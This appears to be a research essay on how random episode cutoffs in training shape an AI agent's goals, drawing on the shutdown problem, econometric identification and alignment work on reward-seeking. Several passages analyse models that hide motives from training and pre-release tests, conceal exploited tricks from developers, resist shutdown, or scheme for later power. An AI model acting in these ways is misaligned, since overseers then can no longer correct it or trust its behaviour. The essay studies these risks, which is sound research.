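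In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to how much a POST agent can lose. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a POST agent ignores that pressing a button could give it more time to do useful work. It will press the button only half the time, however many coins the extra time would bring, so the loss has no upper limit.

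Thornley replies to this kind of comparison that the tax-dodger cares about staying out of jail, whereas a POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This answers the charge that the agent is inconsistent, but not the complaint that it loses coins. The loss is hard to avoid, because an agent that values extra time for the coins it brings has a reason to pay for that time. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely capable agents are to resist shutdown if they do value extra time.

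Thorstad thinks the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent that cared about what people want might likewise treat a request to shut down as a sign that continuing would turn out badly. In the coin example, the agent would infer from the request that its later rewards were probably negative, so it would have no reason to pay for more time.

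## Can behaviour in training show which goal was learned?

If the chance of termination is the same at every step, and the agent gets no warning of termination and can't influence it, policies with quite different goals can make the same choice in every situation that arises in training. A record of those choices, however long, then can't show which goal a policy has. Some goals do lead to different choices, but only if training includes investments whose rewards arrive after a long delay.

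### Three explanations for the same choices

In the coin world with a hazard of 0.1, an agent can harvest 1 coin now or invest and receive 3 coins later. An explanation of its choices needs a goal, which sets how much the policy cares about coins at different times, and a belief, meaning whatever in the policy makes its choices respond to the odds of a cutoff. At least three combinations fit:

- A policy with a bounded goal and a correct belief about the hazard multiplies a coin's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, because that is the chance that the episode continues.
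- A policy with an impatient goal and no belief about cutoffs expects every coin to arrive, but cares 10% less about it for each step of delay.
- A policy with a far-sighted goal and the belief that a cutoff ends all payoffs also multiplies by 0.9, because it doesn't expect any coins after the cutoff.

All three agents value the 3 coins at 2.7 if the coins arrive after one step and at 0.36 if they arrive after 20, so the agents accept the quick investment and refuse the slow one. They also agree on every other offer, because hazard and discounting are equivalent. Fedus and colleagues show that this equivalence holds for every action in every state, so even agents that choose partly at random, with odds that depend on these values, would have the same odds.

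Let δ be the factor by which a policy discounts a coin per step of delay, and let s be its estimate of the chance per step that the coin remains available. The two multiply, as happens when a discount factor is added to random cutoffs, so the policy's choices reveal only the product δs. A product of 0.9 fits δ = 0.9 with no perceived hazard (1 − s), δ = 1 with a perceived hazard of 10%, or any combination in between, such as δ = 0.95 with a perceived hazard of about 5.3%.

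Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their behaviour. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) sets out a simple model of work and saving over a lifetime, in which a person's patience and perceived chance of survival both multiply the value of the next period. Someone who saves little may therefore be impatient or may expect to die soon. The model also assumes that people place no value on the wealth they leave behind, so their goals are bounded by their own lifetimes, unlike those of a parent who saves to leave an inheritance.

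Doubt about whether a later reward will come can easily be mistaken for impatience. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, children could eat one marshmallow or wait up to 15 minutes for a second. They waited 734 seconds on average in the baseline condition, but only 535 and 394 seconds in two conditions that involved failed commitments. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* reports that children aged five and six waited longer if a partner had promised to wait too than if the partner had sounded unsure. The natural explanation is that the children waited longer when they thought the later treat was more likely, although a child who has been let down may also just feel less like waiting. Someone who saw only the waiting times would conclude that some of these groups were more patient than others.

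### A goal that extends past the cutoff

A policy with a far-sighted goal can also believe that the effects of its actions continue after the cutoff. It then expects the 3 coins to arrive even if the trainer has stopped counting, so it values every investment at 3 coins, however long the investment takes.

If the agent can see a clock, training penalises this policy for investing on the last step. That investment earns nothing that the trainer counts, and the policy is certain to lose the 1 coin it could have harvested instead. In a ten-step episode, this policy scores 27 coins, while one that invests nine times and then harvests scores 28.

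An unannounced cutoff at p = 0.1 removes that penalty. The agent never knows that a step is the last, and investing brings in 2.7 counted coins on average, compared with 1 for harvesting. The best choice is therefore to invest on every step, including the last. The far-sighted policy does this and earns the maximum average score of 27, so training does not select against it.

Training does penalise the far-sighted policy when investments are slow. If the 3 coins take 20 steps to arrive, investing is worth 0.36 counted coins, while harvesting is still worth 1. The far-sighted policy always invests, so it averages about 3.6 coins per episode, compared with 10 for a policy that always harvests.

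At p = 0.1, an investment that returns 3 coins is worth making at delays of up to 10 steps. It is worth 1.05 coins at 10 steps and 0.94 at 11. At p = 0.01, the limit rises to 109 steps. The limit also rises with the payoff, so at p = 0.1 an investment that returns 30 coins is worth making at delays of up to 32 steps. Random cutoffs therefore remove the training pressure against quick investments but keep it against slow ones, and cutting episodes off less often leaves more room for far-sighted behaviour.

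Some far-sightedness can survive even when training penalises it. Let w be the weight a policy gives to a coin that arrives after the cutoff, relative to one that arrives before. This is another product, of how much the policy cares about such a coin and how likely it thinks the coin is to arrive. A bounded goal makes w zero, and so does the belief that a cutoff ends all payoffs. A far-sighted goal with the belief that effects last makes it 1. For a policy that doesn't otherwise discount, an investment that takes n steps is worth

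$$3\,\big[\,0.9^n + (1 - 0.9^n)\,w\,\big].$$

The policy stops investing once this value falls below 1. The table shows how small w must be for the policy to stop, and how much it loses on average in training if it invests anyway.

| Investment of 3 coins | Counted coins on average | The policy harvests if w is below | Average loss from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays after 1 step | 2.70 | Never harvests | None |
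| Pays after 11 steps | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Pays after 20 steps | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Pays after 50 steps | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Made on an announced last step | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

A policy trained only on the 20-step offer could score perfectly while still giving a coin after the cutoff almost a quarter of its normal weight. The 11-step offer rules out almost any such weight, but the penalty is so small that a noisy learning algorithm might barely respond to it. Even with a visible deadline, a policy could score perfectly with a weight w of up to one third, unless the last-step investment returned more. If it returned 300 coins, w would have to be below 1/300.

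### Does the penalty change the goal, the belief or a habit?

The score doesn't depend on how a policy comes to avoid a penalised action. A far-sighted policy that keeps losing coins on slow investments could change in at least three ways.

The agent could stop caring about coins after the cutoff, or about distant coins in general, which would be a change of goal. It could also come to expect no coins after the cutoff, which would be a change of belief. The agent observes nothing after the cutoff, so its observations don't support this belief, and only the scoring favours it. If the investments do produce coins later, the policy would improve its score by adopting a false belief.

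The smallest change is a habit, such as harvesting whenever an offer involves a 20-step wait. The policy would keep its goal and its belief but not act on them in this situation. A habit this simple works only if all the offers are alike. If the trainer sometimes offers 30 coins after 20 steps, investing is worth 3.65 coins on average, 2.65 more than harvesting.

A subtler rule can last longer in training. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes "bounded planning" among its examples of discounting. A bounded planner gives full weight to rewards up to n steps ahead and none to anything later. With n = 10, it makes the right choice on every 3-coin investment at p = 0.1, whatever the delay. It goes wrong only when the payoffs vary. For example, it refuses 30 coins at delays of 11 to 32 steps, when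 it should invest. Bounded planning also differs from a bounded goal, because the n steps are always counted from the agent's current step. On an announced last step it would still invest, since the coins are only one step away.

A trainer can eliminate such rules by varying both the delays and the payoffs. As the offers become more varied, a policy has to come closer to multiplying each coin's value by 0.9 for every step of delay. But the bounded, impatient and far-sighted explanations all predict this behaviour, so more variety of this sort can't show which of them is correct.

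### What economists can recover from choices

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the policy's goal is to collect coins. Without that assumption, even more explanations fit. For any record of choices and any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of immediate payoffs would lead an agent to make those choices. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved this standard result, and Abbring and Daljord (2019) restate it in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

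The models in question assume that choices are partly random, with the better option more likely. In the most common version, the odds of investing satisfy

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{invest})}{P(\text{harvest})} = u_{\text{invest}} - u_{\text{harvest}} + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here u is the immediate satisfaction from each action, Δ is the extra future value that investing brings, and β is the discount factor. The agent's choices determine only the left-hand side. Suppose an agent invests about 85% of the time, which makes the left-hand side 1.7, and Δ is 3. With β = 0.9, the difference in immediate satisfaction must be −1, which is the coin the agent gives up. With β = 0.5 it must be 0.2. With β = 0 it must be 1.7, which describes an agent that ignores the future and likes investing for its own sake, although this framework can't distinguish that liking from a habit of investing.

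*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) gives the intuition that an action's future value depends on the same circumstances as its immediate value, so a change in one can always offset a change in the other.

Even when the discount factor is known, an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its rewards. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that, for agents that choose partly at random in the way just described, one can assign any values to the states and then find rewards that explain the observed policy. In the coin world, for example, two states and two actions make four rewards to find, but the policy supplies only one independent probability per state, so two numbers remain free.

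To make progress, economists add an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some circumstance affects the future but not the present. Aguirregabiria and colleagues mention a study by Chevalier and Goolsbee of students buying textbooks. A book's resale price doesn't affect its use during the course, but it affects how much money the student gets back afterwards. If students respond to the resale price, they must be looking ahead, and the study found strong evidence that they do. In the coin world, a tester could raise the return on an investment from 3 coins to 4. The present step stays the same, so the log odds of investing in the formula above should rise by β.

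One such restriction may still leave several possible discount factors. Abbring and Daljord prove that it narrows them to a set of isolated values, and to finitely many if values very close to 1 are ruled out. In one of their numerical examples, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same data, although they correspond to effective horizons of about 1.5 and 20 steps.

Several discount factors can fit the same response, because an agent's response depends both on how much it cares about the future and on how much its future changes, which can itself depend on the discount factor. Suppose a tester changes an investment so that it returns 4 extra coins on the next step but takes 4 coins away on the step after. With discount factor β, the change is worth 4β − 4β², which is 0.36 at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The agent with β = 0.1 gives little weight to either amount, whereas the agent with β = 0.9 gives substantial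 weight to both, but they nearly cancel out.

If some follow-up action wipes out the effect of the present choice within a certain number of steps, at most that many discount factors fit the behaviour. A standard example is a manager who decides each month whether to replace a bus engine. Replacement always resets the mileage to zero, so only one discount factor fits. Only one also fits in the ordinary coin world, because harvesting on the next step leaves the agent in the same position whether or not it invested on this one.

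Even a single answer wouldn't reveal the goal, because the factor that a tester recovers from an unannounced hazard is the product of the discount factor δ and the survival probability s. To separate the two, economists usually assume that people know the true odds. If the recovered factor is 0.9 and the tester assumes that the agent knows about the hazard of 0.1, then δ = 1 and the agent isn't impatient. If the tester assumes that the agent doesn't know about the hazard, then δ = 0.9, so whether the agent appears impatient depends entirely on the tester's assumption. Abbring and Daljord give a similar warning that data can't show an exclusion restriction to be false if some set of payoffs satisfies the restriction and fits the data.

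A tester can also use a known last period, if the agent places no value on anything after it or the tester knows what that value is. Choices in the last period then reveal immediate payoffs, and choices one period earlier reveal the discount factor. Cao and colleagues make a similar assumption in their result for tasks of fixed length, where the tester has to know the value of the final state. But when a cutoff ends the episode, the value the agent places on what comes afterwards is what is in dispute. If an agent invests on the last step because it expects 3 coins afterwards, a tester using this method would mistake it for an agent that enjoys investing.

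In practice, the answer may also be too imprecise to use. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who discount all future rewards by one factor, and again by a second factor for each period of delay. In theory, exclusion restrictions usually identify both factors. But in simulations of a simple three-period model, the researchers could estimate only the product of the two precisely, because the factors have nearly interchangeable effects on choices. They suggest looking for behaviour that only one explanation predicts, such as paying to restrict one's own later choices. The same approach could work for policies trained with random cutoffs.

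### Tests that could separate the goals

The table compares the three policies that act identically in training with the far-sighted policy that expects payoffs to continue. Harvesting is worth 1 coin in every case. In the continuation test, an agent that earns 1 coin per step can pay 5 coins to halve a hazard of 0.1, which is the earlier offer at a new price.

| Test | Bounded goal, knows the hazard | Impatient goal, no belief about cutoffs | Far-sighted goal, expects payoffs to end | Far-sighted goal, expects payoffs to continue |
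|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training step: 3 coins after one step | 2.7, invests | 2.7, invests | 2.7, invests | 3, invests |
| Hazard removed: 3 coins after 20 steps, and the agent learns that no cutoff will come | 3, invests | 0.36, harvests | 3, invests | 3, invests |
| Last step announced: 3 coins after one step, with no word on whether they will arrive | 0, harvests | 2.7, invests | 0, harvests | 3, invests |
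| Continuation for sale | Gains 10, pays | Gains 0, refuses | Gains 10, pays | Gains 10, pays |
| Payoff after the cutoff: last step announced, with good evidence that the 3 coins will arrive | 0, harvests | 2.7, invests | 3, invests | 3, invests |

Three tests together separate all four policies, though no single test does. Removing the hazard identifies the impatient policy. Once that policy is ruled out, announcing the last step identifies the far-sighted policy that expects payoffs to continue. The remaining two both harvest on an announced last step, but evidence that the coins will arrive changes the choice of only one of them. If a policy starts investing in response to that evidence, it had a far-sighted goal all along, which its earlier belief had hidden.

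Each test has confounds. When the tester removes the hazard, a policy may refuse a slow investment because it is impatient, still expects the hazard despite the announcement, or has a habit of refusing long waits. Measuring the smallest delayed reward the policy will accept gives more detail than a yes-or-no choice. A policy that has no time preference and is fully convinced the hazard is gone should give up 1 coin now for anything over 1 coin in 20 steps, while the impatient policy needs more than 8.2 coins. But a policy that requires 2.8 coins may either discount by 5% per step or still expect a 5% hazard per step.

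Announcing several different hazards helps with this. The impatient policy in the table requires 8.2 coins whatever hazard is announced. A policy that ignores announcements and always acts as if the hazard were 5% requires 2.8 every time. One that discounts by 5% and also takes the announced hazard into account requires 2.8 when that hazard is zero and 7.8 when it is 5%. Cao and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this approach by showing that rewards can usually be recovered, up to a constant, from behaviour observed under two known discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. However, a policy that took the announced hazard into account but always added an extra 5% risk would require the same amounts as the one that discounts by 5%.

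Behaviour on an announced last step is hard to interpret. A policy might harvest because its goal is bounded or because it predicts that payoffs will end. It might invest because its goal extends past the cutoff, but it could also be impatient and take no account of cutoffs, or be acting from habit, since investing in quick payoffs was the right choice on every training step.

A policy that buys continuation values the coins it could still earn, but its goal could be either bounded or far-sighted. The price also matters, because an impatient policy might learn from the offer that there is a hazard. Halving the hazard would then be worth about 1.6 coins, so the policy would refuse to pay 5 coins but might pay 1. A variation of the test can identify a policy that expects payoffs to continue after a cutoff. Suppose the agent has finished its work and is only waiting for 3 coins that arrive on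 the next step. Removing the hazard is worth 0.3 coins to a policy that expects to lose the coins at a cutoff, and nothing to one that expects them to arrive even after a cutoff.

When the payoff comes after the cutoff, a policy that harvests may have a bounded goal, or it may be far-sighted but unconvinced by the evidence. Its goal may also be the score the trainer keeps rather than the coins. Such a policy has no reason to invest, however far ahead its goal reaches, because the trainer won't count the late coins. The tester could check for this by having the trainer add the late coins to the score after the episode. That would give a far-sighted policy whose goal is the score a reason to invest, but it wouldn't give a bounded policy one.

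Many of these confounds involve beliefs, so measuring beliefs separately would help. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues for doing this in economics because many combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices. Surveys now ask for probabilities directly. For example, a question from the US Health and Retirement Study, quoted by Koşar and O'Dea, asks about the percent chance of living to 75 or more.

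If a tester offers a bounded policy a bet on its own cutoff that pays out when the cutoff comes, the policy will refuse at any odds, even if it is nearly certain to win, because it has no use for the winnings. The tester can instead offer a bet on whether another episode will be cut off, and pay any winnings during the policy's own episode. The policy's response shows what it expects of other episodes, which may differ from what it expects of its own. A language model can also state its odds in words, but these are informative about its goal only if they match the odds its choices respond to.

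All of these tests also depend on information that the policy never had in training. A policy that has never seen an announcement about cutoffs may ignore it or respond to it arbitrarily, so its choice would be weak evidence about its goal. A trainer could prevent this by varying the hazard between training episodes and displaying it each time, so that the policy learns what the announcements mean. This training would also penalise impatience. At a displayed hazard of 0.01, a 1-coin investment that returns 3 coins after 20 steps has an expected return of 2.45 coins. A policy that discounts by 10% per step would refuse it and forgo an average gain of 1.45 coins.

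Even with the hazard displayed, behaviour in training still wouldn't show whether a policy had learned a bounded goal or a far-sighted goal with the belief that payoffs end. The two differ only in how the policy would treat coins after a cutoff if it expected them to arrive, and no training score depends on those coins. Which one the policy learns depends on how the learning process generalises from the choices it rewards.

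## Which goals do alignment researchers expect training to produce?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have tried to predict how far ahead a trained system's goals will reach. Some expect goals that stop at the end of the episode, because nothing after it affects the reward. Others expect goals that extend far beyond it, because a goal has no time limit unless something adds one. Another view is that training mostly produces habits tied to particular situations, with no single goal behind them. Very little of this work mentions random cutoffs, so applying it to them takes some inference.

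### How far ahead can training reach?

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the trainer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with one user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly punishes a policy for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If an action's effects a week later can't influence any of the gradients used to adjust the policy's parameters, training can't directly punish the policy for ignoring those effects.

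If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, but it can be much shorter. It can also be longer than the intuitive episode. For example, a trainer might call the prediction of a single token an episode, but the usual way of training language models also rewards computation that helps predict later tokens.

In Carlsmith's gold-coin example, the incentivized episode is the ten minutes in which the trainer counts coins. A model whose goal is to get coins over all time might collect more in those ten minutes than a model with a ten-minute goal, if the all-time goal is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. Training would then favour the all-time goal, even though nothing after the tenth minute affected a gradient. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who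 care about the next trillion years.

His definition doesn't explicitly cover random cutoffs, but it is easy to apply to them. In any single run, the gradient responds only to rewards that arrive before the cutoff, so random cutoffs add no pressure from rewards that arrive after it. Later rewards are less likely to arrive in time, so the incentivized episode ends gradually, with pressure that fades as the delay grows.

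This assumes that the algorithm labels each cutoff as termination. If it labels them as truncation instead, its estimate of later reward also affects the gradient. Carlsmith discusses a similar case in which a person predicts how many coins an action will eventually bring and rewards the model immediately. He leaves such predictions out of his definition, but notes that with them, training on quite short episodes could produce a model that plans far ahead. By the same reasoning, truncation should encourage goals that extend past the cutoff.

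A commenter on Carlsmith's post objected that the whole concept is confused, because the definition identifies which events can cause a gradient but not which goals that gradient will favour. Suppose a trainer could read a model's internal activity and reward it, during the episode, for signs of caring about later events. Every cause of the reward would lie within the episode, but training would push the model directly towards a far-sighted goal. The commenter preferred the term "incentivizing episode" and argued that what matters is how reliably a goal correlates with reward, however indirect the connection.

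Carlsmith had conceded part of this objection in the post. He accepts that a long-term goal can earn more reward than a short-term one, that it is then natural to speak of direct pressure towards it, and that a precise definition might be tricky. The objection still limits what we can conclude from his concept about random cutoffs. A policy earns no reward from coins that arrive after the cutoff, but it may come to care about them for some other reason.

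### Testing whether short-sighted training works

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma to test whether an algorithm ignores later episodes. The agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5.

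The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the algorithm treated each step as a separate episode. A short-sighted agent should defect, because defecting always gives half a point more reward on the current step.

| Training method | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method | Almost always to defect |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Often to cooperate, especially with large populations and frequent selection |
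| REINFORCE with a second REINFORCE loop around it | To cooperate, but only when the outer loop added up rewards over more than one step |
| Q-learning from a special starting point | Mostly to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs |
| Q-learning from an ordinary starting point | Always to defect |

REINFORCE makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. If the agent cooperated on the last step, it now receives an extra point whatever it does. Call this inherited reward b, and let π(a) be the probability that the policy gives to action a. The average effect of b on the policy's parameters is

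$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The inherited point reinforces cooperating and defecting equally, so it has no net effect on which one the agent learns. The agent learns to defect because defecting saves half a point.

This also answers a doubt that Carlsmith raises about his own version of the test, where an agent each day either takes 1 point or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that wakes up to 10 points gets more reward than it expected, and he wonders whether training would then strengthen the policy that led to those points. The basic algorithm wouldn't do this on average, because the extra reward strengthens whichever action the agent takes that day. If the agent wakes up to 10 points on half the days, cooperating earns 5 points on average and defecting earns 6, so training still favours defecting.

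Population-based training adds selection between whole policies by training many learners in parallel and periodically replacing the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. A learner that cooperated on earlier steps enters the scoring step with an inherited point, which makes it more likely to be copied. Krueger and colleagues found cooperation even when selection happened after every step. Their explanation is that a policy that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the last step, so cooperating is correlated with inherited reward without causing that reward.

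Q-learning can make a similar mistake. Its value for each action was the average reward the agent had received when taking that action. An agent that usually repeats itself mostly cooperates after having cooperated, which earns 0, and mostly defects after having defected, which earns −0.5. Cooperating can then have the higher average, even though defecting would earn a higher reward on any particular step. But the researchers got this result only by starting the agent in the cooperative state and giving it an artificial memory of defecting and scoring −0.5. The result shows that an algorithm with a discount factor of 0 can fail to be short-sighted, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

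Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. With swapping, Q-learning agents no longer cooperated most of the time. Swapping also brought population-based training close to the baseline, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made the system shift its users' interests faster.

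In all these tests, one episode could affect the next because the environment carried over. If a trainer resets everything after a random cutoff, the agent can't sacrifice reward in one episode to gain it in another. If files, messages or unfinished investments survive the cutoff, whether training favors such sacrifices depends on the method. Basic policy gradients should still ignore reward from later episodes. But a developer might train several versions of a system and keep the one that collects the most reward over many linked episodes. That selection counts reward from both sides of every cutoff, so randomizing the cutoffs doesn't weaken it. Carlsmith expects this kind of informal selection by researchers to be weak compared with gradient descent.

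### Bounded goals that still serve later episodes

Short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent, and even if it does, the agent may still do things that benefit later episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), an early discussion of whether short-sighted agents would be safe, illustrates both problems with a button. Pressing it gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it.

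However, the agent might reason that the agents in earlier episodes think the way it does. If they all press, each one after the first ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If they all refrain, each gets 0. The agent can't change what its predecessors did, but it may take its own restraint as a sign that they refrained too. It would then leave the button alone to score better in its own episode.

Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent that is past step 1,000, and that the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, its expected loss is greater than the 1 point it would gain by pressing. Unannounced random cutoffs create a milder form of this uncertainty, so even a bounded agent invests on its last step.

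Training should discourage the reasoning about predecessors, because an agent that doesn't press the button loses a point in every episode where it appears. A later commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that policy-gradient training teaches agents to defect in dilemmas like this, as long as similar dilemmas come up during training. Without them, training doesn't correct an agent that refrains from pressing.

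### Why training might favour bounded goals

Carlsmith gives two main reasons to doubt that far-sighted goals will arise by themselves. Gradients don't directly push a policy towards such goals, and they penalise it whenever it gives up reward in the episode for something later. He imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a maths problem. If its only goal is for the problem to be solved eventually, it might spend that time writing a passionate letter urging the world to solve it within a century, which training would penalise.

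Less extreme far-sightedness can also hurt performance, because a policy that considers later effects uses time and computation that could have gone into the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a system with a long-term goal must reason that it should pursue reward only as long as this serves the goal. This condition never changes the system's behavior during training, so the reasoning may gradually disappear and leave a system that pursues reward for its own sake.

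Whether the cutoff is random or fixed makes little difference to this argument. Suppose that thinking takes up steps and that an agent harvests 1 coin per step at a hazard of 0.1. If it spends its first step planning for the distant future, its expected total falls from 10 coins to 9, the same loss as in an episode with a fixed length of ten steps.

A trainer can also deliberately discourage goals that extend past the episode, by offering the model fewer coins now in return for more coins after the episode and penalising it when it accepts. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method, provided that the model doesn't yet understand that it is in training. Once it does, a far-sighted model might refuse the offer to stop training from changing its goals. Random cutoffs already include a version of this test, because slow investments usually pay out after the episode has ended, when they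 no longer earn reward. A far-sighted model that understood its training could refuse those investments too.

### Why training might favour far-sighted goals

Most goals have no time limit. A model that learns to solve maths problems under a five-minute limit may just want them solved, and the limit doesn't give it a reason to stop caring about them after that. Carlsmith compares such a model to people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their influence. The description also fits a far-sighted policy under random cutoffs, although he isn't writing about them.

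The argument seems stronger for unannounced random cutoffs than for fixed limits. Under a fixed limit, a model can learn a budget. Carlsmith's example is an assistant that learns to finish within 100 clicks or keystrokes, though he points out that such a budget may not correspond to any particular amount of calendar time. A random cutoff gives the model no fixed number of steps to learn. The model can't tell when an episode is about to end and observes nothing afterward, so it has little basis for learning a goal that stops at the cutoff.

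An impatient goal would need only one number, the 10% of its value that a coin loses per step, and it fits the rewarded choices just as well. Policy-gradient training reinforces an action according to the return that follows it, and Redwood Research describes a type of policy this could produce, one that wants exactly that return. If the trainer discounts explicitly at γ = 0.9, the return is a discounted sum of rewards, so the policy would have an impatient goal. If the trainer instead uses random termination with γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of rewards up to the cutoff, so the policy would have a bounded goal.

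There is a strong reason to doubt that explicit discounting and random termination teach different goals. When the discounted method uses its exact weights, both methods have the same average gradient for every policy. Two identical copies of a policy, one trained with each method, would therefore receive the same updates on average, including any that shape their goals. Any consistent difference would have to come from the extra noise of random cutoffs or from the late-step weights that common implementations omit.

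Language models may already be inclined to care about reward beyond the current episode. They learn from text that often refers to an AI system by one name across all its conversations, and developers then train them to have a stable character. A model that begins to seek reward may therefore think of itself as every copy that shares its weights, and want reward for all of them. If its episodes never affect one another, caring about the other copies doesn't change its behaviour, so training doesn't penalise it. Ending episodes at random wouldn't change this, because it penalises waiting too long within an episode and leaves separate episodes as isolated as before.

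The pressure against caring about future episodes is greater when episodes interact. For example, some developers reward a model in a separate episode for honestly confessing to a trick it used in an earlier one. A model that cares about future episodes has a reason to hide the trick so that developers don't fix the loophole, but it would lose reward for hiding it.

Longer episodes may also make far-sighted goals more likely, even though they add no direct pressure to care about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith suggests that a model trained on month-long episodes gets more practice at predicting distant consequences and can more easily form goals about them. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that such a model is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained on five-minute episodes. He concludes that training models to pursue long-term goals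 makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether the episodes are long or short.

If that is right, a trainer who lowers the hazard makes far-sighted goals somewhat more likely. At a hazard of 0.01, the average episode has 100 steps, but one in a hundred lasts more than 458. These long episodes could expose an agent to distant consequences that it would never encounter with a fixed limit of 100 steps.

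### Putting odds on the outcomes

Researchers can compare these arguments using the behavioural selection model (2025), which Redwood Research builds on. The model treats a trained system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the system does. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead to its own selection, for instance by earning reward. To make a prediction, a researcher draws a diagram of what an action can cause, from reward during training to influence after release, and asks how effectively each candidate motive would get itself selected.

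Under a simple version of the diagram, three kinds of motive do about equally well:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely connected to being selected.
- Schemers want something that selection makes possible, such as power later on, and pursue reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all behave equally well in training, so researchers have to use other considerations to predict which one training will produce. The number of possible goals favours schemers, because a great many long-term goals would lead to the same strategy. Speed favours fitness-seekers and kludges, which don't have to work out why reward is useful. Tests before release can favour schemers, which have a reason to hide their motives.

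Random termination changes which choices earn the most reward, but it doesn't determine which goals training produces, because bounded, impatient and far-sighted policies can all make those choices. In this model, the outcome depends on simplicity, speed and what the system learned earlier.

A 2026 forecast applies similar reasoning to near-future models that want reward for its own sake. It tentatively gives a 55% chance that such a model cares only about reward in its current episode. It gives a 25% chance that the model cares about reward in other episodes and hides this during training so that training doesn't remove the motive, and a 20% chance that it cares about reward in other episodes without hiding it.

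The forecast favours the bounded goal because near-future models probably won't be good at protecting their motives from training, their idea of who they are is probably easy to reshape, and at least some of their training episodes will probably interact. But current training mostly keeps episodes separate. If that continued, the case would be weaker, and ending those episodes at random wouldn't restore it.

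These figures don't transfer directly to the coin world. They cover only models whose goal is reward, not those whose goal is coins or those with no unified goal. Even for reward-seeking models, the forecast gives a 45% chance of goals that extend beyond the episode, so it doesn't support much confidence that their goals will stay within it.

A bounded goal may also not last. Redwood Research expects that if a system has mostly short-term goals and a few weak long-term ones, the long-term goals could well prevail once it starts to reflect on what it wants. The system has a reason to preserve a long-term goal, but little reason to preserve a wish to maximise immediate reward.

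### Habits without a single goal

A policy may not have a single, coherent goal. Carlsmith notes that for much of training, a model might perform well with only a tangle of rules of thumb and competing impulses. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) similarly suggests that a model that tries to please its graders might learn what they check for in each kind of task, without learning anything that applies across tasks.

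Everyday experience with language models gives some support to this view, but people disagree about it. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that a model that sought reward in every situation would be much less useful and trustworthy than the models people use. A commenter replied that they and other users have had worse experiences than the essay suggests.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment that suggests training produces something more general than separate habits. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents about what graders reward. In one copy's documents, graders preferred a particular coding style and another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed.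 The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies' code then differed, with each copy following its own graders' preference.

They applied this to successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The difference tended to grow over the run, while differences between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. Since the documents were new to the model, a fixed habit of writing code in one style can't explain the result. Højmark and colleagues also found the effect on honesty. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded had much more influence on whether it broke a promise to complete a task at the late stage than at the early one.

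The measure doesn't show how far ahead the model's goals reach. A model could follow its graders because it wants reward in this episode or because it wants influence later, and the test gives the same result in both cases. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* considers the first explanation more likely for current models but identifies no clear way to confirm it. It suggests changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over its long-term aims and checking whether it still tries to please them.

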